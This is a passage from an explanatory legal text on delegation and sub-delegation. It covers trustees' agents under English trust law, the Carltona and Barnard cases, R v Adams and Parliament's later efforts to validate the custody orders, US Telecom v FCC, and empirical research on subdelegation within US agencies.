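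An agent also takes on the restrictions that come with the function. Under section 13, someone who invests for the trustees must consider whether each investment suits the trust and whether the portfolio is diverse enough. The contract cannot remove these duties.

Under section 14, trustees may allow an agent to appoint a substitute only if it is reasonably necessary. The same test applies before they limit the agent's liability or let the agent act despite a possible conflict of interest. This part of the Act does not define "reasonably necessary", but the phrase must mean more than convenient.

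Section 15 adds requirements for delegating asset management, which covers investing, buying property for the trust, and managing or selling trust property. The trustees must prepare a written policy statement to guide the agent, with a view to the best interests of the trust. The agreement with the agent must be in writing or evidenced in writing, and must include the agent's promise to secure compliance with the statement.

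While the agent is acting, section 22 requires the trustees to keep the arrangement under review. When circumstances call for it, they must consider whether to intervene, and if they see a need, they must do so by giving directions or dismissing the agent. If the agent manages assets, the trustees must also check that the agent is following the policy statement and revise the statement if necessary.

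Section 23 makes trustees liable for an agent's acts only if they failed to take proper care when they made the arrangement or reviewed it. If they allowed the agent to appoint a substitute, they are liable for the substitute's acts only if they failed to take proper care when they agreed to that term or reviewed how the agent used it.

Under section 24, an agent's authorisation remains valid even if the trustees exceeded their powers in giving it, for example because they forgot the policy statement. This differs from the default in agency law, where an unauthorised substitute usually cannot bind the principal. Section 24 protects people who deal with the agent, since a seller of shares does not have to ask whether the trustees wrote a policy statement. The beneficiaries can still complain that the trustees acted improperly, but they cannot use the mistake to cancel the agent's purchases.

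### A manager who wants a second manager

Suppose two sisters hold £600,000 on trust for their late brother's children and want a London firm to invest it. The firm proposes to pass £150,000 of it to a specialist firm in Tokyo to invest in Japanese shares.

The sisters first need a written policy statement. It might set out how much income the children need for school fees and limit the holding in any one company to £30,000. They also need a written agreement in which the London firm promises to secure compliance with that statement. If they want to let the London firm use the Tokyo firm, the same agreement should include that permission, and they should record why it is reasonably necessary. The permission would be hard to justify if the London firm could buy a fund of Japanese shares instead.

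Suppose the Tokyo firm puts £90,000 into one company, which collapses. The London firm promised to secure compliance with the £30,000 limit, so the trust has a claim against it for breach of contract, unless the agreement limits the firm's liability. The trust's position against the Tokyo firm is weaker, because that firm's contract is probably with the London firm alone. The sisters would face the problem that the Calico Printers' Association had with its foreign bank.

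The sisters are not liable if they took care over the agreement and the reviews. If the London firm's quarterly reports had shown the oversized holding for a year and neither sister had read them, the sisters would lose the protection of section 23 and might have to pay for the loss that a timely instruction would have prevented. If the Tokyo firm had stayed within the limit and Japanese shares had simply fallen, the trust would bear the loss, because nobody had done anything wrong.

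The London firm might also have hired the Tokyo firm without asking. That would breach its agreement, and the London firm could not rely on section 24, which concerns trustees who exceed their own powers. The sisters would be liable for this breach only if they had been careless in choosing or reviewing the London firm.

The sisters could avoid some of these problems by appointing the Tokyo firm themselves, with its own agreement and policy statement. They would then have a direct contract with it. The Act does not allow two agents to exercise the same function separately, so the sisters would have to make clear which firm managed which part of the portfolio.

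### A claim against a distant agent

The reform takes a remedy away from beneficiaries. Under the Washington rule of 1927, they could recover from a trustee whom they knew and who probably lived nearby. Now a careful trustee is not liable for a manager's mistakes, and the remaining claim is against a firm that someone else chose, perhaps in another state. That claim belongs to the trust, so beneficiaries also depend on the trustee to pursue it.

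Some American states have tried to make that claim easier to pursue. Under the Wyoming Statutes' *Delegation by trustee*, an agent who accepts a task from the trustee of a Wyoming trust submits to the Wyoming courts, despite any contrary term in the contract. The Maine Legislature has allowed beneficiaries to ask a court to review a trustee's choice of agent and the fees paid, and the court can order the agent to refund excessive fees. Neither rule helps much if the agent has no money left, as Speight's family would have found with Cooke.

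Langbein argued that the ban served beneficiaries badly because it left investment decisions formally with trustees who often lacked the skill to make them. Trustees needed little expertise when most trusts held a family's land, but today's trusts mostly hold financial assets, and he compared managing a portfolio to stomach surgery. He thought well-meaning trustees would inevitably turn to advisers and only claim to decide for themselves. A brother-in-law serving as trustee who took the ban literally and picked the shares himself might lose more than a professional would, and the beneficiaries' right to sue him is worth little if he cannot pay.

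That reply is sound, but Langbein's own account limits its force. He wrote that well-advised settlors had for decades included a power to delegate in the trust document, and that the ban mainly affected people with bad lawyers or none. If so, the ban left fewer amateurs in charge of investments than the surgery comparison suggests. His reply also supports letting trustees delegate, but does not show that they should escape liability when the agent is at fault. The Law Commission's *Trustees Powers and Duties Consultation* raised vicarious liability as a possible standard, which would have let trustees employ agents while remaining liable for their faults. The Act adopted the more lenient standard. Its defenders would probably say that few relatives would agree to serve as trustees, often unpaid, if they had to guarantee a fund manager's work.

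The reformed rule therefore relies heavily on review, and Langbein expected the rule to encourage more people without investment experience to become trustees. Such a trustee can check whether a manager has kept to a £30,000 limit, but will find it much harder to judge whether the manager is any good, and may have hired the manager because he lacked the experience to make that judgment.

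## Ministers, officials and boards: Carltona and Barnard

Statutes give a minister far more powers than one person could use, and officials use them mostly without the minister's knowledge. A strict rule against sub-delegation would stop a department from functioning. The English courts dealt with this problem during the Second World War, in a dispute over a food factory.

The Defence (General) Regulations 1939 allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property. The Commissioners never met, and the Minister of Works and Planning, who was also First Commissioner, exercised their powers. In 1942 the ministry took over the factory of Carltona Ltd. An assistant secretary, a fairly senior civil servant despite the title, made the decision without the minister's personal involvement and signed the letter to the company. Carltona argued that the requisition was invalid because a commissioner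 had to make it in person.

The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quoted Lord Greene's explanation that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". He said there had no doubt been thousands of requisitions and that the regulation could not have meant the minister to consider each one. Willis, writing in 1943, thought the presumption against delegation was weak for ministers, and after *Carltona* it hardly applied to them.

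### The official as the minister's other self

English lawyers usually say that *Carltona* does not involve delegation. The official acts as the minister's *alter ego*, so in law the official's decision is the minister's own. According to the Bar Council's 2020 essay *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, the ordinary limits on delegation therefore do not apply. Because the minister has not delegated the power, he does not have to keep the close control that Willis's test demands, and the decision is valid even if he has not seen the file.

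The justification is that the minister is responsible to Parliament. Lord Greene said that a minister must answer there for what officials do under his authority, and for leaving an important matter to someone too junior. The people affected therefore know who is answerable, which was Lord Denman's concern in *Miles v Bough*. This protection is political, and a question in Parliament may not return a factory to its owner. But the owner can also ask a court to review the official's decision as if the minister had made it.

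The distinction between *Carltona* and delegation is partly one of terminology. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a serving UK Supreme Court justice, calls *Carltona* "a form of delegation", though not in the usual legal sense, and warns against assuming that it covers automated systems. American courts reach a similar result by presuming that Congress allows delegation to subordinates.

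In later cases, courts considered which officials may act for a minister. In *Oladehinde* (1991), the Home Secretary had authorised certain immigration officials to decide whether to issue notices of intention to deport. The House of Lords allowed this. Lord Griffiths said that the person deciding must be suitably senior and someone for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility. The wording of the Immigration Act 1971 also helped the government, because in three other places the Act expressly required the Home Secretary to exercise a power personally, and it contained no such words about these notices.

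Judges were less sure whether some decisions are too serious for an official. In *Golden Chemical* (1976), an official had used the Secretary of State's power to ask a court to wind up a company. Mr Justice Brightman accepted that this power could do great damage, but held that this made no legal difference. He said a minister might decide such a case personally because it was politically necessary, but the law did not require it.

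*Doody* (1993) concerned the minimum period that a life prisoner must serve before the Home Secretary could consider release. Junior ministers had set some of these periods. The Court of Appeal approved this practice, partly because there were 274 mandatory life sentence cases to consider in 1990 alone, and partly because junior ministers are also answerable to Parliament. The House of Lords later endorsed this part of the judgment.

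### A sugar beet field and two dock disputes

Boards and committees cannot normally rely on *Carltona*, because their staff do not work for a minister who answers for them in Parliament. In *Allingham v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries* (1948), wartime regulations let the minister tell farmers what to grow, and he had lawfully passed this power to county committees. The Bedfordshire committee decided that Allingham's land should grow eight acres of sugar beet, but left its executive officer to choose the field. The officer chose one and served a notice, and magistrates convicted the farmers of disobeying it. The High Court quashed the conviction because the committee had no power to delegate the choice of field.

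Choosing a field requires judgment, and the regulations allowed the power to pass from the minister to the committee and no further, even though the officer may well have known more about the soil than the committee did. If the minister had kept the power, a suitable official in his own department could probably have chosen the field lawfully.

*Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953) concerned discipline in the London docks. A statutory scheme kept a register of dockers and gave local boards the power to suspend them. Employers and workers were equally represented on these boards. The London board passed a resolution that left its disciplinary powers to the port manager. After a dispute over unloading sugar, he suspended Barnard and several other men. They appealed to a tribunal, which upheld the suspensions. They learned only after they had sued that the manager had suspended them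 without the board.

The Court of Appeal declared the suspensions void. Lord Justice Denning said that a public body can often delegate an administrative function but rarely a judicial one. He treated suspension as judicial because someone had to decide whether the men had broken the rules and what penalty they deserved. The scheme did not permit the board to hand that decision to the port manager. Sales cites *Barnard* for the point that Parliament often intends a particular person or body to make a decision. This point was especially strong in the docks because the board included workers' representatives, a protection that a docker lost when the port manager decided his case.

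The board could not make the suspensions valid by approving them afterwards. Denning reasoned that if it had no power to authorise the manager in advance, it had no power to ratify what he had done. The tribunal's decision could not make them valid either, because it had no valid suspension to uphold. The short time limit for the usual order quashing an official decision had run out before the men discovered what had happened, so the court granted a declaration instead.

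In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), Vine failed to report for a job, and the local board's disciplinary committee removed him from the scheme. The House of Lords held that the board could not delegate this power to a committee either. Lord Somervell looked at the nature of the duty and the character of the body that held it, much as Willis had recommended, and not only at whether the power was "judicial".

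Vine received £250 in damages and a declaration that his dismissal was invalid. A wrongfully dismissed employee can usually claim only damages. The declaration mattered more to Vine than the money because it meant he was still on the register, which he had to be to work in the docks.

### What it means for an act to be void

Unlike a private principal, a public body that has delegated a power unlawfully cannot ratify the result. It can itself consider the case and make a new decision, but that does not make the first one valid.

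The court does not ask whether the decision was sensible or whether the right person would have decided the same way. A test based on the likely outcome would leave a board with little reason to do its own work, since it could wait for a challenge and then say that it agreed with its manager. The test would also be hard to apply, because nobody can say with much confidence what the London board of employers and workers would have decided after hearing from the suspended men. Still, the court's approach can seem wasteful if the board would have suspended the same men for the same period, since declaring the suspensions void then mainly rewards them for discovering a procedural mistake.

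In practice, a void act stands until someone challenges it, and the people affected may not know that they can. In the following case, the relevant document came to light only after more than 35 years.

### The custody order of July 1973

In August 1971 the government reintroduced internment (detention without trial) in Northern Ireland. Detention began with an interim custody order. The police could hold a person under it for 28 days, or longer if the Chief Constable referred the case to a commissioner. On 21 July 1973 a Minister of State, who ranked below the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, signed an order for Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. A commissioner decided that Adams should stay in detention. He tried to escape on Christmas Eve 1973 and again in July 1974. Courts convicted him of both attempts in 1975 and sentenced him to a total of four and a half years.

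Adams did not appeal at the time. In 2009 he learned of a July 1974 legal opinion that the government had released under its 30-year rule on old documents. J. B. E. Hutton, the legal adviser to the Attorney General, had written it when prosecutors asked about charging Adams and three others over the first escape attempt. The prosecution went ahead even though Hutton thought a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each custody order personally.

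The law in question was article 4 of the Detention of Terrorists (Northern Ireland) Order 1972. Its first paragraph let the Secretary of State make a custody order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. Its second required a signature on any order "of the Secretary of State", and let ministers of three ranks provide it, from the Secretary of State down through Ministers of State to Under Secretaries. Both sides assumed that William Whitelaw, the Secretary of State in 1973, had not considered Adams's case himself.

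Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal dismissed Adams's appeal in 2018 because it presumed that *Carltona* applied. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in May 2020. Lord Kerr thought that the drafters had deliberately separated making an order from signing it. He questioned why the second paragraph would refer to an order "of the Secretary of State" if a junior minister could make one. On this reading, the decision to detain was discretionary and belonged to the Secretary of State alone, while signing the order was a ministerial (non-discretionary) act that three ranks of minister could perform.

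The seriousness of the power also supported this reading, because it allowed detention without trial for a potentially unlimited period, whereas the prisoners in *Doody* had already been convicted. So did the fact that Whitelaw could practicably have decided each case himself. Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, considered every custody order personally.

The order was therefore invalid and the detention unlawful. The offence of escaping from lawful custody requires the custody to be lawful, so the court quashed both convictions, 45 years after the trials. It did not ask whether Whitelaw would have made the same order.

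The list of people who may sign could also be read as a limit on *Carltona*, excluding civil servants but allowing junior ministers to decide as well as sign. That would explain why the list stops at Under Secretary. Kerr's reading fits the words "of the Secretary of State" better, but it is odd that a junior minister could then sign an order he had no power to make.

The decision also had a weak factual basis. Policy Exchange's *The Supreme Court’s misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020) points out that the judgment never names the Minister of State who signed the order. If Whitelaw did consider the case, the order was valid even on Kerr's reading.

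### Did the judgment unsettle Carltona?

Critics worried more about ordinary government than about internment. In Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*, the barrister David Lock wrote that officials had perhaps generally assumed they could act for a minister unless the statute clearly said otherwise, and that this assumption might need reconsidering. Kerr had doubted whether the law presumes that *Carltona* applies, and preferred to look in each case at the statute's framework and language and the gravity of the consequences.

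The third factor causes the most trouble. The Bar Council essay asks whether a minister must now personally review the cancellation of a passport, or a notice that leads to a tenant's eviction. Officials who cannot tell may send decisions to the minister to be safe, which delays them. Brightman had warned in *Golden Chemical* that a test of seriousness would leave officials "groping in a perpetual twilight".

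The decision is narrower than this criticism suggests. Kerr called his view of the presumption provisional, and said that the wording of article 4 would have displaced any presumption. He also accepted the results of two earlier Northern Irish cases about liberty, in which junior ministers had extended a suspect's detention and revoked a prisoner's release on licence. Neither statute in those cases separated making a decision from signing it. A court could therefore confine *Adams* to statutes with similar wording, but officials cannot yet be sure that it will.

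The essay proposes a new statute that would confirm ministers' power to act through civil servants but reserve sufficiently serious decisions for ministers themselves. Parliament would set the criteria in advance, so officials would not have to guess which decisions were reserved. It would be difficult to write criteria precise enough to use.

### Parliament tries to validate the orders

Parliament can validate an act after the event, which the London dock board could not do. Ekins and Laws, in *Reversing the Supreme Court’s judgment in R v Adams*, supported an amendment from Lord Faulks and Lord Godson that would have made the junior ministers' orders lawful and barred compensation. The government then proposed its own version. Section 46 of the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023* treats the power to make custody orders as having always belonged to both the Secretary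 of State and the junior ministers who could sign them.

In February 2024 the High Court in Northern Ireland found parts of sections 46 and 47 incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission, the court relied on the right to a fair hearing and the protection of property. Such a finding puts pressure on the government to change a British statute but does not cancel it.

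The Labour government first planned to repeal both sections through a remedial order, a shorter procedure for correcting breaches of the Convention. Seventeen MPs and peers raised the issue 27 times. In October 2025, ministers took the repeal out of the order and left it to a new Northern Ireland Troubles Bill (UK Government, *The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 (Remedial) Order 2025*, 2025).

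UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), a written statement from November, describes the government's new solution. Clauses 89 and 90 of the Bill would treat any custody order by a junior minister as an order of the Secretary of State, and as always having been one. The 2023 Act had given junior ministers the power, whereas the Bill attributes their orders to the Secretary of State, as *Carltona* does with the acts of officials. Adams has applied for compensation for a miscarriage of justice, and the clauses would prevent him from receiving it.

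Ministers argued that the grounds for detaining Adams were sound and that the Secretary of State would have made the same decision on the same material. The law on void acts normally excludes such arguments about likely outcomes. Ministers also said that nobody had questioned the orders when the law was made or in any earlier case. This may be true of the court cases, but Hutton had questioned the orders in 1974, and Rees may have decided to consider every order himself because of legal advice. The order was unlawful because Whitelaw had not made the decision. The government instead said it was unlawful because he had not signed it, but the law allowed a junior minister to sign.

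The stronger argument for retrospective validation is that ministers in 1973 believed they were following *Carltona*, and that Parliament may correct what it thinks is a misreading of its own legislation. The Bar Council essay opposed such validation before the 2023 Act, because it would undo the principle that decisions about fundamental rights deserve the most careful attention from those answerable to Parliament. Validation also removes a remedy that a court has already recognised, which goes further than changing the rule for future orders.

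The Bill is not yet law. Most of the political argument has been about its many other provisions, including those on investigations into deaths during the conflict. The House of Commons passed it by 330 votes to 178 on 20 October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict* (2026). The House of Lords debated its principles on 2 December. Conservative peers withdrew an amendment that threatened to delay it, as Head Topics' *UK Government Averts Crisis as Lords Drop Northern Ireland Legacy Bill Challenge* reported, so it can now go on to detailed scrutiny.

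London Loves Business' *Lords accused of risking veterans’ protection as Troubles legislation faces fresh threat* gives 29 April 2027 as the deadline for the Bill's remaining stages. If it misses that deadline, sections 46 and 47 will stay on the statute book unless the government repeals them another way.

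## An agency that let states decide: U.S. Telecom v. FCC

American courts generally let officials use the powers that Congress gave to the head of their department. They are much stricter when an agency passes a decision to someone outside it. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether the FCC, the national telephone regulator, could leave part of its job to the states.

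### Renting parts of a rival's network

States historically gave one company a monopoly on local telephone service in each area. Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, explains that economists thought competition was impossible because no newcomer could profitably build a second network. In a telephone network, a wire called a loop runs from each customer to a switch that routes calls, and trunk lines connect the switches. But a newcomer might be able to buy its own switch even if it could never afford to run a loop to every house.

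The Telecommunications Act of 1996 therefore required the established companies to rent parts of their networks to newcomers, and let the FCC decide which ones. The FCC had to consider, at a minimum, whether going without a part would "impair" a newcomer's ability to provide the service it wanted to offer. The FCC had also set rents well below what the established companies had spent on the equipment, so newcomers wanted more parts on the list than the established companies did.

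The FCC's first two definitions of impairment failed in court. In 1996 it counted any rise in a newcomer's costs or fall in its quality of service as impairment, and the Supreme Court rejected this in 1999. The FCC then said that lack of access must "materially" diminish the newcomer's ability to provide its service. The D.C. Circuit rejected that definition in 2002. Every new business has some costs that an established one does not, and the FCC had not separated these from costs connected with natural monopoly. The FCC had also applied most of its requirements to the whole country, although conditions differed between markets.

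The FCC tried again in 2003, now defining a newcomer as impaired if the barriers it faced were likely to make entering the market uneconomic. One difficult question was whether newcomers serving homes and small businesses were impaired without access to the established companies' switches. When a newcomer with its own switch won a customer, a technician had to disconnect the customer's line from the old switch, wire it to the new one by hand and move the phone number at the same time. This "hot cut" could delay or interrupt service. The FCC found that newcomers throughout the country were impaired without access to the established companies' switches, mainly because of hot cuts. But the evidence showed that the cost of hot cuts varied from place to place, and the court had just criticised the FCC for ignoring such differences.

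The FCC's solution was to make its national finding provisional and let each state's utility commission make exceptions. It argued that the state commissions knew local conditions better and already regulated telephone companies, and that the task was very large. Under its rules, a state had to end the renting of switches in any market with at least three competitors to the established company, or with at least two other companies that rented out their own switches. In other markets, the state had to judge whether competition was feasible anyway. If a state did not finish the analysis within nine months, the FCC would do it.

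These rules left the states more freedom than they appear to, because the states had almost unlimited discretion to decide what counted as a market. Suppose three competitors served a city centre and none served the suburbs. The state would end the renting of switches only in the centre if it treated the centre as a separate market, but in the suburbs too if it treated the whole area as one market. A company that disliked the result could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to give one.

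### Subordinates and outsiders

The established companies challenged the arrangement, and the court ruled for them in an opinion by Judge Stephen Williams. The FCC argued that an agency may pass its powers to state commissions unless Congress has ruled this out. Williams replied that the FCC had misread the earlier cases, because whether an agency may delegate when Congress is silent depends on who receives the power.

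The court presumes that Congress allowed sub-delegation to a subordinate unless there is evidence that it did not, but sub-delegation to an outsider is unlawful without positive evidence that Congress authorised it. In Stephenson's example, a statute tells the Attorney General to make a decision. She may leave it to her deputy unless the statute clearly requires her to decide personally, but she needs express authority to leave it to someone outside the Justice Department. State commissions are outsiders even though they are public bodies with their own powers over telephone companies.

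The London dock board might have done better under this test than it did in *Barnard*, because its port manager was probably a subordinate. A court could still have treated the workers' seats on the board as evidence that the board had to decide for itself.

The presumption in favour of subordinates followed two Supreme Court cases about subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or give evidence. In *Cudahy Packing Co. v. Holland* (1942), the Court held that the official who enforced the federal wage law could not let his regional directors issue them. The statute expressly let him delegate investigations, and Congress had removed from the bill a clause that would have let him delegate subpoenas too. In *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co.* (1947), the Court allowed the official in charge of price controls to delegate the same kind of power to his district directors. His statute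 had no comparable history, and it gave him a broad power to make regulations.

Nou's *Subdelegating Powers* quotes the Court's practical reason in *Fleming*, that the official "could hardly be expected, in view of the magnitude of the task", to use his personal discretion on everything. Lord Greene had given much the same reason in *Carltona* four years earlier. Williams cited *Fleming* for the presumption, but its reasoning is not obviously limited to delegation within an agency, since the FCC also had a large task and had said so.

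Williams therefore needed other reasons for treating outsiders differently. The first was accountability. An agency clearly remains responsible for what its own officials decide, but people may not know whom to blame if an outsider decides. The second was that an outsider may not share the agency's national perspective and may pursue aims that conflict with the agency's or with the statute. Delegating to outsiders, he wrote, "aggravates the risk of policy drift inherent in any principal-agent relationship".

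The same kind of drift sent the hats to Caracas in *Catlin v. Bell*. Williams used "principal" and "agent" in the broad sense common in economics, where a principal is anyone who relies on someone else to act. Congress already relied on the FCC, and the FCC's order added the states to the delegation chain. A state commission might care more about low phone bills this year than about encouraging companies to build new equipment, although Congress wanted both considered.

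The court objected to drift, but it had also told the FCC to allow for local differences. According to Stephenson, these positions are consistent because the FCC could reach different results in different markets as long as it used the same criteria. If 50 commissions decided, they might use different criteria too.

The FCC also asked the court to defer to its reading of the statute under *Chevron*, a 1984 case that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Williams said the statute was not ambiguous, because Congress does not have to write "Thou Shalt Not" to withhold a power. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but this does not weaken the decision, since the FCC lost even while *Chevron* was good law.

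### Conditions, facts and advice

In the cases the FCC had cited, Williams found three ways an agency can involve an outsider without handing over the decision.

An agency with broad power to grant permits can require an outsider's approval, if that approval is reasonably connected to the agency's own decision. The superintendent of the Fire Island National Seashore could therefore refuse to let someone drive there unless a neighbouring town had issued a similar permit. An agency can also use an outsider to gather facts. One federal agency hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centres, but decided for itself which to certify. An agency can also ask for advice. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit held that Washington's financial control board could not give its powers over the city's schools to a board of trustees, but suggested that the trustees could make recommendations.

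Of these, conditions give the outsider the most power, because its refusal can decide the outcome. In Willis's cinema example, an American court might have accepted the film censors' certificate as a reasonable condition rather than an unlawful delegation, since the censors' view was clearly relevant to whether a film was suitable.

The FCC's arrangement did not fit any of these descriptions. The statute told the FCC itself to consider impairment, but the states would decide almost all of that question. Although the FCC described their role as fact-finding, they would need judgment to decide where a market begins and ends and to apply a general standard to it.

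An agency also cannot make an unlawful delegation lawful by formally approving the outsider's decisions. Williams wrote that it may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice, and that vaguely claiming the final say is not enough. The FCC had offered to hear complaints, but its oversight was "neither timely nor assured".

Stephenson thinks a small change might have made the arrangement lawful. Each state commission could have sent the FCC a recommendation and a report on local conditions, and the FCC could then have issued the decision. Even if the FCC had accepted nearly every recommendation, the losing company would have had an FCC decision to challenge in court.

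That suggestion also shows how hard the limit on rubber-stamping is to apply. If the FCC received 300 recommendations and adopted them all, it might have read each one carefully or read none. Williams did not say how much consideration is enough, and Stephenson criticises the framework for leaving agencies unsure how far they can rely on outsiders. Willis's requirement that an authority direct "its own mind" to a matter had the same weakness. A court could ask whether the agency had ever changed a recommendation, or whether it could explain why a particular one was sound, which Learoyd could not do for his brickfield. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a similar issue about a private company that submits figures to the FCC for approval, and rejected the challenge.

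Striking down the states' role left the FCC's national finding on switches without local exceptions. The court rejected that finding too, because the FCC had accepted that a national rule without such exceptions would conflict with the 2002 decision. Williams suggested that the FCC could set its own criteria, based for instance on how many hot cuts each established company had carried out and how quickly. State regulators asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the federal government opposed their request in a Justice Department filing, *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. USTA*. The FCC had to write new rules.

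### Actuaries and unemployed fathers

Stephenson, a Harvard law professor who was Williams's clerk at the time, praises the opinion for bringing order to a confusing set of cases. He also discusses two earlier cases that do not fit it well.

*Tabor v. Joint Board for Enrollment of Actuaries* (1977) concerned a federal board that certified actuaries to work for pension plans. Applicants could qualify by passing the board's exam or by joining a private actuarial society, which required passing the society's exam. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim of unlawful sub-delegation in a footnote, saying that the board "superintended" the whole process. Williams treated the case as part reasonable condition and part fact-finding. Stephenson prefers to describe it as fact-finding, since passing the society's exam is evidence that someone is a competent actuary.

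But the board did not help design the societies' exams or review them directly, and someone who passed a society's exam did not need to take the board's. If that was enough supervision, the FCC could argue that it supervised the states just as closely, because it had written the general standard, set out specific triggers and promised to step in if a state missed the deadline.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Batterton v. Francis* (1977) is harder to explain. A federal programme paid benefits to families with unemployed fathers, and the statute required unemployment to be "determined in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary" of Health, Education, and Welfare. The Secretary let each state choose whether to exclude fathers who were out of work because of a labour dispute, or because of conduct that would disqualify them from unemployment pay under state law. The Court upheld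 this. Williams did not discuss the case, probably because none of the parties had cited it.

Stephenson suggests two ways to reconcile it with Williams's framework. The Secretary may simply have taken local policies into account, as the Fire Island superintendent did. Or the wording may matter, since a power to set standards leaves the states more room than a duty to define unemployment. The law on actuaries also involved setting standards, whereas the telephone statute told the FCC to consider impairment when deciding which parts to include.

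The explanation based on wording is plausible, but it makes the framework less useful. Part of the framework's appeal was that an agency could tell whether a delegation was lawful by asking who received the power and what they did with it. If small differences in wording can change the answer, the agency has to interpret each statute separately, much as Willis and Lord Kerr recommended.

### Local knowledge

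The FCC's main justification was that state commissions knew more about their own telephone markets. Williams did not respond to this argument, which is surprising because courts often give weight to expertise when they review government agencies. Stephenson accepts that the result could be more work for federal agencies and less accurate decisions.

He defends the result anyway. Agencies are strongly tempted to pass hard choices on to states and private companies. Newcomers and established companies were both lobbying the FCC intensely over which parts of the network to include, and it would have been convenient for the FCC to send them to 50 state capitals instead. On Stephenson's account, Williams thought it more important for the agency Congress had chosen to take responsibility than to get every market right. If Congress prefers local knowledge, it can authorise the delegation.

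The objection is also somewhat weaker because the FCC could still use what the states knew. Williams allowed it to collect facts and recommendations from them, so it mainly lost the time it would have saved by not deciding. That is a real burden if there are hundreds of markets. The Court in *Fleming* thought Congress could not have meant one official to bear such a burden, although an official can share the work with subordinates.

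### Who decides inside an agency

The weaker part of Williams's reasoning may be his claim that responsibility "clearly" stays with an agency when it delegates to subordinates. Research on how agency heads delegate suggests that responsibility can become hard to trace inside an agency too.

Nou distinguishes two kinds of sub-delegation. In a reviewable one, the subordinate makes a first decision and the agency head can reverse it. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let its administrative judges decide cases but kept the right to review their decisions. In a final one, the subordinate's decision is the agency's decision. Nou argues that an agency head might give up the right to reverse a bad decision because promising not to interfere encourages the subordinate to learn more. A subordinate has little reason to spend months investigating a question if the head may ignore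 the result.

Her theory predicts that heads will make final delegations when they and their subordinates want similar things, and when reviewing each decision would take a lot of work. If the subordinate's aims are too different, the head will keep a veto.

The Clinton administration delegated a decision in this way before it published the results of the 2000 census. The parties disagreed over whether to adjust the count statistically for people the census had missed, an adjustment Republicans expected to help Democrats. The Secretary of Commerce proposed to let the director of the Census Bureau make the final decision, because a review by the Secretary would at least look political. Dan Miller, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on the census, objected that delegating a decision is different from giving up the power to reverse it, which the Census Act did not allow.

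These delegations are common. The Environmental Protection Agency once counted more than 500 of its own. Luis Aguilar, a former SEC commissioner, said the SEC had delegated authority to its staff in more than 376 rules, and warned new commissioners that they might read about a "Commission action" in the newspaper and have no idea what it was.

Agencies often delegate to career civil servants, whom a new president cannot simply replace. *Submerged Independent Agencies* (Feinstein and Nou, 2022) gives an example from the FCC. In 2011 the commissioners voted three to two, along party lines, to let the head of the wireless bureau settle disputes about mobile data roaming. Three years later the bureau's head, a career official, decided a dispute in favour of T-Mobile. The two Republican commissioners disagreed and publicly asked for a vote of the full commission, but the chair never held one.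 Under Williams's test, a court would presume that this delegation was lawful because it was made within the agency, even though two of the people whom Congress had put in charge could not get a vote on the decision.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on such delegations even more heavily. *Submerged Independent Agencies* cites a study that found career employees issued "almost all" of the agency's 1,891 rules from 2001 to 2018.

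Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic subdelegation*, tried to measure subdelegation across the government. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, from June 1979 to August 2019. They found 5,549 delegations and coded 1,400 by hand to train a program to recognise the ones that gave someone real discretion. The program excluded ministerial tasks and advisory roles, leaving 3,358 delegations, of which 1,596 went from political appointees to civil servants.

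One of their examples is a long delegation chain. Congress told the Secretary of Agriculture to identify national forest land unsuitable for timber production. The Secretary passed this power to the Chief of the Forest Service, who passed it to more than 170 forest supervisors. In 2016 the supervisor of Alaska's Tongass National Forest, which covers 17 million acres, used it to protect old trees from logging.

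Feinstein and Nou then compared the political views of agency heads and civil servants, using records of their donations to election campaigns. Agencies delegated more when the two groups had similar views. Agencies where the groups were fairly far apart made an estimated 1.5 fewer delegations a year than agencies where they were fairly close, although the plausible range is 0.5 to 3.3. This is a large difference, because the average agency made only about one a year. The result supports Nou's prediction, but only a small minority of civil servants donate, and they may not be typical.

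The authors also suspected that appointees delegate to sympathetic civil servants so that their policies will survive a change of government. They therefore expected such delegation to rise in the last three months of a presidency before the other party took over. The estimates were positive in all 18 versions of their analysis but statistically significant at the usual level in only 10, and they call this evidence mixed. There was no similar rise when a president had won a second term. Their explanation fits poorly with the first two years of Donald Trump's first term. In each of those years, appointees delegated more to civil servants than in any year under Barack Obama, although Trump's advisers were openly hostile to the civil service.

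Agencies almost never take these powers back. Judging by the averages, they publish about one revocation for every 140 delegations. This may be because the delegations have worked well, or because new appointees do not know about them. Revoking one can also be politically damaging. In 2020 Health Secretary Alex Azar stopped FDA staff from signing new rules and reserved the power for himself, and an outside group and a congressional subcommittee criticized the move. The next administration reversed his decision.

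The figures exclude delegations that agencies made in staff manuals, minutes or conversation, so they probably understate the practice. They also do not record how often civil servants made decisions the agency head would have rejected, which would be the best measure of drift.

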